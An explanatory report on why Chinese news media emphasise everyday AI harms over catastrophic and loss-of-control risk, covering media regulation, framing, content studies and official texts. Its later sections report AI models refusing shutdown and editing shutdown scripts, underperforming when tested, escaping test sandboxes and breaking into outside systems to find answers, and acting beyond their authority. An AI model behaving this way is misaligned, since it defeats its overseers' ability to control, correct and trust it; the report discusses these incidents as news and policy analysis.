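# Why Chinese media cover everyday AI harms more than catastrophic AI risk

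## What do "everyday harm" and "catastrophic risk" mean, and how do Chinese news media work?

Newspapers, websites and social media accounts in mainland China regularly report on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly fraud, fabricated news and job losses. They mention human extinction and machines that escape human control far less often, although in 2026 some Party publications began to write about AI that people cannot stop. This imbalance also matters outside China because Chinese firms build advanced AI systems. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), an article by Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that the risks China sees will influence the safety of systems around the world.

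### Everyday harm, catastrophic risk and loss of control

Everyday harm is harm already happening to identifiable people. For example, a pensioner sends her savings to a scammer who has cloned her grandson's voice, or an illustrator loses clients to an image generator.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For example, an AI system could help a small group design and release a lethal virus. Some Chinese scientists take such possibilities seriously. Sheehan notes that Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won computing's Turing Award, co-wrote a 2023 paper warning of "large-scale loss of life" and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

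Loss of control (失控) is the form of catastrophic risk that Chinese documents mention most often. It means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, run its servers. The agent copies itself to other machines and keeps working after staff order it to shut down. An agent that disobeys once but stops when an engineer cuts the power has malfunctioned, and its operators still have control. Some definitions are broader than others. A report summarised in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a list of work by an AI safety organisation, sorts cases into deviation, "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control.

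The Chinese word 失控 is looser than the English phrase "loss of control". It can also describe a skidding car or a lost temper, so a headline that uses it may have nothing to do with catastrophe. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC; 国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), the main internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities. It wrote that supervision should prevent "misuse and 失控", but the products in question are companions for emotional conversation.

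Attacks on power grids are harder to classify because they vary in how much damage they do and whether anyone ordered them. If criminals use an AI tool to black out one district for an evening, the result is everyday harm. If a hostile state uses AI to bring down a national grid in winter and thousands die, that is a catastrophe, but the software did what its operators wanted. The operators have lost control only if an AI system attacks the grid against their wishes and they cannot stop it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists cyber offence and loss of control as separate categories. Nobody can classify a news item about "AI attacks on infrastructure" if it leaves out both the scale of the damage and who was behind it.

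Mass unemployment counts as an everyday harm, however large it grows, because it neither kills people on a mass scale nor takes control away from them. Some writers define catastrophic risk more broadly. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, cites the strategist Benjamin Hilton, who includes AI that helps authoritarian governments shape public opinion. The narrower definition excludes this use of AI because humans remain in charge.

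### One story, two frames

How a newspaper presents an AI fraud can matter as much as whether it reports the fraud. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing*, which became a standard account, that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which defined a civil war abroad as the problem, identified communist rebels as its cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and suggested American support for the other side.

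Here is an invented AI story in a version that blames a swindler:

> Police have arrested a man who used face-swapping software to pose as a retired teacher's grandson on a video call and take 80,000 yuan from her. Officers called it a shameless crime against the elderly. They advise residents to hang up and call the relative back before sending money.

And the same story in a version that blames the system:

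> A retired teacher has lost 80,000 yuan to a scammer using software that now lets anybody fake a face in a minute. The software's developer released it without checking what people could do with it, and is already training a stronger version. Engineers call this reckless and want a law that keeps such products off the market until their makers can show they are safe.

Both versions could be accurate. In the swindler version, the cause is a thief, so an arrest and some advice settle the matter. An arrest would change very little in the other version, because the cause is a way of developing technology that would continue afterward. A reader of that version could easily go on to ask what a much more powerful product might do.

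Entman stresses that omissions can guide an audience as strongly as inclusions. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the text said that a programme would save 200 of them, 72 percent of subjects preferred it to a gamble. When the text said that 400 would die under the same programme, 22 percent did. He also describes the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, in which the news presented a choice between immediate war and sanctions with war later. The frame left out negotiation, so journalists did not find it newsworthy and it gained few supporters. But Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on readers. A study that counts frames in Chinese newspapers can therefore show what editors published, but it does not measure what the public fears.

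### Who publishes, and who supervises them

Party media are official outlets of Party or state bodies. They include *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee; Xinhua, the state news agency; and *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. Provincial Party committees directly manage their own Party dailies. *People's Daily* sets the tone for other outlets, according to *Understanding the audience in framing research*, a study of Chinese reporting on HIV.

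Commercial media earn their money from advertising, subscriptions or traffic, but they are not fully separate from the Party. China Media Project's *Chinese Media 101* (2012) describes the vast majority of mass-circulation city papers as spin-offs of Party papers. The city papers had to support themselves through advertising but remained politically tied to the Party's press bureaucracy.

Self-media (自媒体) are accounts that individuals or small firms run on platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin. An account needs official approval to provide news, and in August 2025 regulators told 15 platforms to mark approved accounts with a red "V", China Daily reported. Many popular accounts also work with agencies that plan, produce and promote their content. Since 1 September 2026, rules from five government bodies, including the CAC and the police ministry, have required these agencies to vet what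 their signed accounts post (*全链条治理流量造假、网络暴力，《互联网信息内容多渠道分发服务管理规定》今日起正式施行*, 2026, from IT之家, a Chinese technology site). Penalties range from a warning to loss of a licence. The banned practices include "maliciously collecting and rehashing negative information", which could cover much ordinary criticism (Zheng, *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies*, 2026, is the source of the quotation).

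The Central Propaganda Department, officially the "Publicity Department" in English, is the Party body responsible for ideology and the press. According to State Media Monitor, a 2018 reform moved news publication functions into the department. It now controls the agency that licenses newspapers and magazines. Provincial and city propaganda departments do similar work locally.

The CAC is the main supervisor online. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from a Stanford University project, describes it as a single office with two nameplates, one for the Party and one for the state. The Party lists it directly under the Central Committee, not under the Propaganda Department, where writers often place it. The CAC and the Propaganda Department do share leaders. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the department, according to Lingua Sinica's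 *Cyberspace Administration of China*, a profile on a China Media Project site. The CAC writes rules for online content, issues press cards and online news licences, and punishes offenders. It polices the internet alongside other agencies. A July 2026 draft from 国家互联网信息办公室 (2026), the CAC's Chinese name, assigns content to the CAC, market access to the telecommunications ministry, cybercrime to the police and threats to national security to the state security agencies.

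The CAC also requires companies to file their AI models with it before launching them to the public, as Colville explains. A journalist who questions the safety of an approved chatbot is therefore also questioning a decision by the agency that supervises online news.

All these outlets work under "public opinion guidance", the policy that the Party must steer news and public discussion to keep the regime stable. It took shape after the Party crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Since 2013 officials have paired it with "positive energy", meaning uplifting content that shows the Party and government in a good light. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) describes a forum on the subject in Zhengzhou that March, which the CAC co-organised. Weibo's executive editor-in-chief and staff from *People's Daily* took part in a session on making official messages go viral.

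### How an official notice reaches local papers and phones

The Propaganda Department can require newspapers to run an article from Xinhua or another central outlet, usually on the same day and with few changes. Waight, Yuan, Roberts and colleagues (2025) call this "scripted propaganda" in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*. To detect it, they searched about 11 million articles from 46 local newspapers for near-identical texts that ten or more papers ran on the same day, then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked directives.

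SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford summary of the work, reports that scripts rose from 6.1 percent of articles in Party papers in 2012 to 7.8 percent in 2022. On front pages, the share rose much more steeply, from 6.7 percent to 20.3 percent in 2021. Commercial papers carried fewer scripts (the summary gives their 2022 share as 6 percent in one place and 4 percent in another), but on key political dates the figure passed 30 percent. About a tenth of crime stories were scripts. Most articles on most days were not scripts, so direct orders to reprint cannot explain most of what Chinese papers say about AI or anything else.

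Orders matter more when a danger is new. The same researchers examined 708 newspapers in the first months of COVID-19. Until shortly before the Wuhan lockdown of 23 January 2020, the papers together ran fewer than 50 articles a day on the disease, nearly all of them scripts. Afterward they ran 10,000 to 15,000 a day. Judging by searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, the public was already interested while independent reporting lagged.

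News websites and apps may republish news only from sources on a CAC list, which had 1,456 names in August 2025, according to the China Media Project (2025). The list includes some official government accounts and excludes ordinary self-media. The CAC removed Caixin, a respected business outlet, in 2021. In 2025 it dropped *Sanlian Life Weekly*, a magazine that had published sensitive investigations, as Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout* reports. Both can still publish, but other sites are no longer allowed to republish their stories. For an editor at a news portal, a police notice on an approved account is easy and safe to use.

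Official notices also tend to end arguments that began on social media. In *From platform carnival to official discourse*, Li and Hu (2026) followed three online controversies, none of them about AI. One began in October 2023, when a four-year-old girl vanished from a Shanghai beach. Her family appealed for help online, a Weibo hashtag attracted many users, and they suspected first an abduction and then her father. The police concluded that she had drowned by accident, and their report became the accepted version. Li and Hu found that platform algorithms favoured the official accounts in all three cases, though other theories kept circulating in fragments. Because they chose only controversies that had ended in an official resolution, their study shows how official notices end such arguments but not how often.

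### Why "AI safety" is easy to misread

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. According to Sixth Tone, an English-language news site in Shanghai, AI safety is about human control over AI, while AI security covers matters such as content and cybersecurity. A Chinese official who says *anquan* may mean either or both. Sheehan cites a phrase senior leaders often use, that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The context suggested to him that, for years, they mainly meant national security and China's own control over the technology, though to a foreign reader the phrase sounds like a worry about humans losing control of AI.

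The ambiguity has led to disagreement. In December 2024 leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Colville urged caution, because ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to official standards of March 2025 that put political security, meaning the security of Party rule, ahead of other risks. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a sample set treats efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as "undermining national unity". Colville's evidence is strong on what Chinese law makes companies test for, but weaker on what their engineers worry about privately.

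Readers can also make the opposite mistake of taking every mention of "security" as a reference to censorship. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a Chinese think tank's "AI Security White Paper" has a passage on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and on Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a scholar at Tongji University wants the state to treat extinction-level risks from AI as a matter of national security. "National security" can also include everyday harm. One Chinese article on ChatGPT and national security, which Arcesati and Creemers discuss in *Chinese Assessments of AI* (2024), covers public opinion, leaks of government data, crime and mass unemployment. Official English versions do not resolve the ambiguity, since the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, uses both "safety" and "security"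 within a few lines.

The surrounding text is usually the best guide to what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan noted that the call appeared in a passage on disasters, food and drug safety and biological threats, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. He concluded that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public. It was less clear which dangers they meant. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy, and a later *People's Daily* article called for research into "frontier safety technology".

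## How much Chinese AI coverage concerns everyday harm, and how much concerns catastrophe?

Two hypothetical newspapers each publish 1,000 articles about AI in a year. The first runs 100 articles on dangers, with 90 on everyday harms such as fraud, false news or lost jobs, and 10 on machines that escape human control. The second runs 400 articles on dangers, with 360 on everyday harms and 40 on loss of control. Both papers give a tenth of their risk coverage to catastrophe, but the second paper's readers come across each kind of danger four times as often.

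The example contains two measures that are easy to confuse. The risk share is the percentage of all AI coverage that concerns any danger, 10 percent in the cheerful paper and 40 percent in the worried one. The catastrophe share is the percentage of risk coverage that concerns catastrophe, 10 percent in both. A complaint that Chinese media neglect catastrophic risk could refer to either measure.

A low risk share and a low catastrophe share also need different explanations. An editor who loves technology and growth will print fewer stories about danger of every kind, which lowers the risk share. The catastrophe share can be low even when stories about danger are plentiful, because an editor who finds fraud safer to write about than extinction may make nearly all of them about fraud. Researchers have gathered useful evidence on the risk share in China, but none of those cited below has published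 a catastrophe share for Chinese-language news, so the answer on catastrophe depends on comparison and inference.

### How rare catastrophe is in other countries' news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified the articles that described effects of AI, summarised each harmful effect in a sentence and sorted the sentences by type. At least one harm appeared in 16,312 articles (38 percent). Of those, 7.24 percent mentioned an existential risk, such as human extinction or loss of control over AI systems. Existential risk therefore appeared in about 2.8 percent of all the articles.

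The table gives the results for the six categories that GPT-4o could recognise well enough. The right-hand column is the middle column multiplied by 38 percent. One article can report several harms, so the figures in each column do not add up to a total.

| Type of risk | Share of articles that report harm (%) | Share of all AI articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6 | 19.3 |
| of which economic, including jobs | 25.3 | 9.6 |
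| of which deception and manipulation | 18.5 | 7.0 |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9 | 12.5 |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| Existential | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Environmental | 1.9 | 0.7 |

Economic harm alone appeared in more than three times as many articles as existential risk. Regions differed only slightly. Existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of harm articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent in North America, and its share was lowest in Africa. Newspapers nearly everywhere therefore write far more about jobs and deception than about extinction.

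The 7 percent is a rough figure. When two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of the summaries by hand, GPT-4o had found 95 percent of the ones they considered existential, but a quarter of those it put in that category belonged elsewhere. Its instructions defined "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone had copied the text from the category above, but the output seems to reflect the category's name rather than its definition. Other choices pushed the figure down. For example, a chatbot that explains how to build a biological weapon counted under content safety, although the result could be a catastrophe. But even if the true figure were 5 or 10 percent, catastrophe would still be a minor theme.

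*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team of Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, but not China. It found harm in 12,385 of 31,252 articles from the same period, or 40 percent. Both studies draw on the same database of online news, so their agreement on the risk share is not independent confirmation. The six-country study used a different list of risks, from an MIT catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists. That catalogue has no separate category for loss of control, which falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" together with chatbots that work badly and decisions that nobody can explain.

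That mixed category appeared in 20 percent of American harm articles, 19 percent of British ones and 15 percent of Indian ones. Most coverage of loss of control would fall within it, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on that coverage than an estimate of it. Within the category, left-leaning American outlets wrote more about unreliable systems, while right-leaning ones wrote more about AI that could wipe out humanity. Everyday misuse was much more common. Articles on malicious actors, a category that includes scams and disinformation as well as cyberattacks and weapons, made up 31 percent of harm articles in the United States and 38 percent in the United Kingdom.

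A sample that goes beyond English-language news points the same way. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The main themes were education, professional work, governance and inclusion. Western newspapers also did not all become more alarmed after ChatGPT appeared. In *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), researchers at the University of Malaga scored 1,682 headlines from ten European and American papers on how independent of humans they made AI seem. The score rose by about 11 percent overall, but it fell in the national papers.

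### What Chinese newspapers and news accounts publish

The 27-country collection includes only 549 articles from China, about 1 percent of the total and 5 percent of the Asian articles. Nearly half of the Asian articles came from India. Allaham and colleagues gave no separate results for China, and at the worldwide rate only about 15 of the 549 would mention an existential risk, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

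The language is also a problem, because English-language papers in China, such as *China Daily*, are written largely for foreigners, and their editors may choose to cover different dangers than they would for Chinese readers. Other comparisons share this weakness, including Nguyen and Hekman's 2022 study of AI news in the United States and China, which compared *The Washington Post* with the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language paper in Hong Kong.

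*Contested Chinese dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2022) analysed a much larger Chinese sample of 140,000 articles about AI. They appeared between 2015 and 2018 on People's Daily Online, the Party newspaper's website, and on WeChat, where organisations and individuals publish articles through public accounts. Coverage on the two platforms was similar, although the researchers had expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view. Companies and government bodies dominated both, and most of the discussion was about the economic promise of AI, in strongly positive language with little critical debate. The study found no prevalent topic about social or ethical questions on People's Daily Online.

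This suggests a very low risk share for those years, but it is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the method could have missed hundreds of articles about machines that escape control. Zeng and colleagues used a topic model, a program that groups articles by words that often occur together. If many articles mention robots, factories and wages, the program will probably find a topic about automation. Researchers choose how many topics it looks for, and this team tried between 10 and 80. With 80 topics, the average topic covers 1.25 percent of the material. A theme that took up half a percent of the 140,000 articles, or 700 articles, would probably be absorbed into a bigger one, such as scientific research. The team also removed rare words before running the model, which is normal practice but makes rare themes even harder to detect.

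The findings are also dated. All the articles appeared before ChatGPT was released, and the earliest came out before the government announced its 2017 plan for developing AI. In *AI anxiety?*, Wang, Downey and Yang (2023) also used topic models, but covered a longer period, from 2011 to 2022, and nine newspapers from the United Kingdom, China and India. They found both hopeful and fearful stories about AI, and concluded that debates mostly reflected each country's own priorities and worries. Fear of AI is therefore not unique to one country, but the study period ends just as ChatGPT gave newspapers much more to write about.

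Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* describes 23 of the most influential Chinese investigative reports published on WeChat between 2019 and 2023. Most were sceptical of AI or hostile to it. They described dating apps that trained users to click on the "right" profiles, addictive algorithms built from people's behaviour, and software that watched workers and made decisions about them. The best-known report, in *People* magazine, followed food delivery riders who risked their lives to meet an app's deadlines, and it made the phrase "being trapped in the system" famous.

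The riders' loss of control over their working day is an everyday harm, because they lost it to a company whose software was doing what the company wanted. None of the main criticisms that the researchers identified concerns catastrophe. American investigative reporters focused more on discrimination by algorithms, which is also an everyday harm. The focus on everyday harm may be due as much to how investigative reporters work as to which country they work in, since they look for victims and documents, and AI has not caused an extinction that would provide either. Twenty-three hand-picked reports also cannot show what share of Chinese coverage was critical.

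### Who writes more about lost jobs?

The evidence on lost jobs contradicts the usual picture of China. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* (Wang et al., 2025) compares how newspapers in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India wrote about AI that produces text and images. It combines topic models with Cave and Dihal's scheme for sorting stories about AI into hopes and fears. The fears include obsolescence, in which machines leave people with no work to do, and uprising, in which machines turn against their makers.

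British and American papers published more negative stories about AI, emphasizing job losses and misinformation. Chinese and Indian papers were more hopeful and wrote about technological leadership, economic growth and social progress. Chinese papers therefore gave less prominence to two of the everyday harms they are said to cover heavily. They could still write more about AI fraud, since the comparison does not show which country's papers cover it most.

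This result counts against the claim that Chinese papers publish more stories about lost jobs than British ones, but they could still devote a larger share of their risk coverage to jobs. Suppose the cheerful newspaper prints 30 stories about lost jobs among its 100 articles on dangers, while the worried one prints 100 among its 400. The worried paper has published more than three times as many job stories, but they make up 25 percent of its risk coverage, compared with 30 percent in the cheerful paper.

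The evidence best fits a modest version of the premise, in which Chinese newspapers publish relatively little about the dangers of AI, and what they do publish probably leans towards everyday harm, as it does in other countries. If that is right, China differs from Britain or America more in how much of its AI coverage concerns risk than in how much of that risk coverage concerns catastrophe. Explanations that apply to every danger, such as official enthusiasm for AI, would then account for more of the difference than those that apply only to extinction. A count of how often Chinese-language news covers catastrophic risk could still overturn this, because present evidence doesn't rule out that catastrophe makes up only 1 percent of risk coverage.

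India provides a partial check on the job finding. Allaham and colleagues compared six countries and found that 29 percent of India's articles on AI harm concerned socioeconomic and environmental risks, against 37 percent in both the United States and the United Kingdom. Only Israel's share was lower than India's. This category includes jobs, but also inequality, weak regulation and data centres' electricity use. India's low share is consistent with Wang and co-authors' description of a hopeful Indian press. India has no equivalent of China's Central Propaganda Department, so a press can apparently play down economic harm from AI without one.

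Ittefaq and colleagues also recently compared the frames, tone and trends of AI news in 12 countries. Their work is more relevant to whether coverage is positive or negative than to how much of it concerns catastrophe. Allaham and colleagues mention it as one of many studies that map AI news in general, and they note that such studies rarely focus on risks. This helps explain why researchers have studied the tone of AI coverage much more than the dangers it describes.

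Although the Chinese press is hopeful about AI, *People's Daily* itself reported in 2025 that 71.59 percent of young respondents were worried about good jobs and the impact of AI, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*.

### What people write about on WeChat, Zhihu and Weibo

Ordinary internet users have raised the question of humanity's fate with little prompting from newspapers. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) covers 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts from late 2014 to the end of 2020. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site popular with students and technology workers. Researchers wrote nearly half of the WeChat articles, and members of the public wrote about two thirds of the Zhihu posts.

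WeChat authors worried most often about who is responsible when AI goes wrong (18.1 percent of concerns), followed by privacy (16.5 percent) and bias (16.1 percent). Concerns for humanity made up 10.3 percent and concerns about jobs 8 percent. Most of the examples of bias came from abroad, such as an Amazon recruitment program that favoured men. The only Chinese examples were platforms that charged some customers more than others.

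On Zhihu, jobs accounted for 11.7 percent of concerns and privacy for only 2.9 percent. Mao and Shi-Kupfer give 9.1 percent for the future of humanity, but that figure is probably too low, because they also rank jobs second and describe humanity's future as a particular emphasis of Zhihu users. Mao (2022), in a summary under the same title, again stressed that Zhihu users were especially concerned about humanity's future.

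"Concerns for humanity" is a broad category, however. It includes the fear that AI will surpass people and threaten the human race, which was especially common on Zhihu before 2018 and often came from science fiction. It also includes the worry that machines will make care and teaching less human, which has little to do with catastrophe. Even so, educated Chinese internet users were discussing AI as a threat to humanity years before the Party press did, so unfamiliarity with the idea cannot fully explain why newspapers rarely covered it.

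The choice of search term can also change the result a lot. Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", and 27.1 percent of their WeChat articles stressed risks, while only 7.1 percent judged AI to be mainly beneficial. Most of the others weighed both sides or gave no verdict. Zeng and colleagues had searched WeChat for AI in general and found strong enthusiasm. Both findings can be right, because people who write about ethics tend to see problems, and they were a small minority of those who wrote about AI. The two percentages for humanity therefore describe conversations about ethics, not everything that Chinese people wrote about AI.

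Kuang and Liu (2024), in *Risk Characteristics and Semantic Imagery of Generative AI*, looked at Zhihu again after ChatGPT had appeared. They found that discussion of AI risk centred on ChatGPT's possible short-term effects on information and AI's possible long-term effects on human society. Even the long-term theme was less about catastrophe than it sounds. Users mostly treated AI as a voluntary, low-harm risk, although they felt uncertain about it. The specific dangers they named were mainly threats to national security and to their own income. They often responded by studying and keeping up with the technology, or by trusting that the industry would deal with the problems as it developed.

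Zhang (2025), in *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, examined 20,037 posts about AI ethics on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions wrote about following the rules, while ordinary users were more often satirical, angry or anxious, and argued about misinformation, plagiarism and who counts as the author of a work. A campaign about cheating with AI, an everyday harm, drew 2.3 billion views.

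Zhang also reports that posts with "existential or justice-oriented concerns" received up to 7.3 times as much engagement as posts in line with official policy. This is weak evidence of a large audience for catastrophe, because the category combines existential worries with complaints about fairness, and the complaints could account for most of the response. The gap may also have more to do with who was posting than with what they wrote about. Accounts with a gold "V", which Weibo gives to individuals with a large following, averaged 117.95 likes per post. That is also 7.3 times the average for accounts with a blue "V", which belong to organisations and averaged 16.09. In any case, likes measure how readers respond to a post, not how often a subject is covered.

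Like all research of this kind, Mao and Shi-Kupfer's study was limited to what the researchers could still find. They searched Sogou and Baidu years after some of the posts had appeared, and could not retrieve any that censors, platforms or the people who wrote them had already deleted. These deletions could have made everyday harm look either rarer or more common than it was. It would look rarer if, for example, a platform removed an angry post about layoffs but left a philosophical one about extinction. Some of the remaining posts may also have come from commentators whom the authorities pay to guide opinion.

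The last difficulty is that all of these studies use data from before 2026, when Party publications began to write about AI that escapes human control. Zeng and colleagues' data end in 2018, Mao and Shi-Kupfer's in 2020, the nine-newspaper study's in 2022, the 27-country collection's in October 2024 and Zhang's in January 2025. A new count might not show the change very clearly either, because it would give an essay in *Qiushi* the same weight as a gadget review. Even if officials all over the country read the essay, it would make no visible difference to a percentage based on 140,000 articles.

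## Where and when do Chinese media speak of AI escaping control?

A Chinese standards committee wrote about AI competing with humans for control in September 2024, and the Communist Party's theory journal wrote that AI might threaten human survival in November 2026. Between those dates, Xi Jinping raised the subject in a public speech, and newspapers and news apps ran long stories about AI agents that had broken out of tests. The audience for these texts ranged from officials who draft standards to people who follow the news on their phones.

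### Three versions of a safety framework

The committee, TC260, has issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Framework is guidance, not law. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a copy from a European standards office in China, dates the first version to 9 September 2024. That version's stated purpose was partly diplomatic, to build agreement on AI safety among governments, companies and international organisations.

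In that version, the drafters wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, and that might compete with humans for control. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this was the first time China had explicitly described such a scenario.

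Version 2.0 came out on 15 September 2025, during the national cybersecurity week, the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* reported (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). The drafters made the scenario more abrupt. AI might make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, and only then gather resources, copy itself and seek power. They also added "preventing loss of control" to the Framework's principles. Reuters noted that an expert commentary on the CAC's website later tied that principle to threats to human survival.

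*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes emergency measures in version 2.0, such as "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters warned that AI could help terrorists learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They also wrote much more about work, including a steep fall in demand for traditional labour, so the revision gave more space to both everyday harm and catastrophe. Sheehan and Singer left open how the Party ranks the nearly thirty risks on the list, but noted that control of political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules so far.

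By the time TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026, it had incidents to describe as well as scenarios. The preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, because models have begun to improve themselves, and that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. A box in the text, which names no company, describes models that refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script, models that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and into outside systems.

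TC260's Framework lists deceiving testers and refusing instructions among the flaws of the technology itself, beside false answers and biased training data. It lists escape from human control separately, among AI's wider effects on society, ethics and the environment. Developers who read the Framework for practical guidance will therefore find early signs of loss of control presented as faults to fix now, and catastrophic loss of control as a more distant possibility. The Framework also calls for research into agreed rules for "catastrophic risks", but the same paragraph makes innovation the first priority.

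### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended in person. One of the four questions he posed was "When machines begin to think, how should humans coexist with them?" (translated by Chen and Gu, 2026, in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, *Global Times*). He also asked for close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks (内生和衍生风险) and said AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times.

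The phrase "intrinsic and derivative" covers more than catastrophic risks. In the Framework, intrinsic risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities, while derivative risks are AI's wider effects. Those include escape from control but also lost jobs, as the law scholar Wen Yuheng explained on the state television programme *News 1+1* (2026). An official could therefore act on the phrase by addressing unemployment first.

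Xi's use of the term "loss of control" (失控) in the speech is harder to explain away. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of specialists' comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified it as his first known use of the term about AI in particular. He had used it in January about future technologies in general, at a study session of the Party leadership. Arcesati still doubted that China's leaders share the worry of foreign safety researchers, who fear an AI with goals of its own. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's theory journal had treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI.

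Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place in his speech, while leaders used to mention it dutifully near the end, alongside other governance topics. Lu attributes the change to Chinese models having nearly caught up with American ones. When they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem. Now China wants to lead on AI governance abroad, so it has to show that it shares foreign concerns. Lu left open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

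Three texts published after Xi's speech contain an identical Chinese sentence, which calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. They are *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a 24 July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about who should take the blame if AI runs out of control; version 3.0 of the Framework, from September; and *Qiushi*'s November essay. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China found the same list of measures in the speech, which is very probably the common source. The repetition suggests how a leader's words make a subject easier to write about, because an editor who repeats such a sentence takes no political risk. For the same reason, the repetition is poor evidence of what any of these writers personally fear.

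### Escaped agents and American warnings in the news

Chinese outlets had written about extinction before Xi's speech. In April 2025, 新智元, a WeChat account that covers AI, ran an article headlined "Doomsday Timeline is Here!" about *AI 2027*, an American forecast in which AI takes over the world. Sina Finance and *The Paper*, a news site in Shanghai, also carried the article.

In July 2026 the press had a real incident to cover. During a hacking test that OpenAI ran in a closed environment, some of its models got onto the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers. 贺一 (He Yi, 2026) covered the incident in *AI失控，反噬开始* ("AI Out of Control: The Backlash Begins"), an article for the popular magazine 南风窗. He Yi mainly criticized the American companies, which had long argued that AI was too dangerous to leave to anyone else.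 The article also cautioned that the escape did not mean AI had become conscious.

*Guangming Daily*, a central Party newspaper, used the word "runaway" (脱缰, literally "slipped the reins"). In *当AI开始"越界"，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱*, written for the paper, 曹元龙 (Cao Yuanlong, 2026) described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and British tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic acted beyond their authority in 10 of 122 runs. Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University told Cao that the issue was that AI's ability to act on its own had crossed a threshold and safety rules had fallen behind, not whether AI had suddenly gone out of control.

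Both articles credit a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with blocking the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reports only that Hugging Face used it to analyse the intrusion. Reuters also reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, evaded a test environment of Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

Warnings of human extinction appeared in Chinese news apps in September, when employees of American AI companies began to make them in public. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation of a *Global Times* report of 10 September with "Doomsday Warning" in its headline. The report relayed concerns from three Anthropic researchers that AI out of control could destroy humanity within the decade. Guangming Online, the website of *Guangming Daily*, also carried the report. But the *Global Times* soon attacked Anthropic's call for slower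 development.

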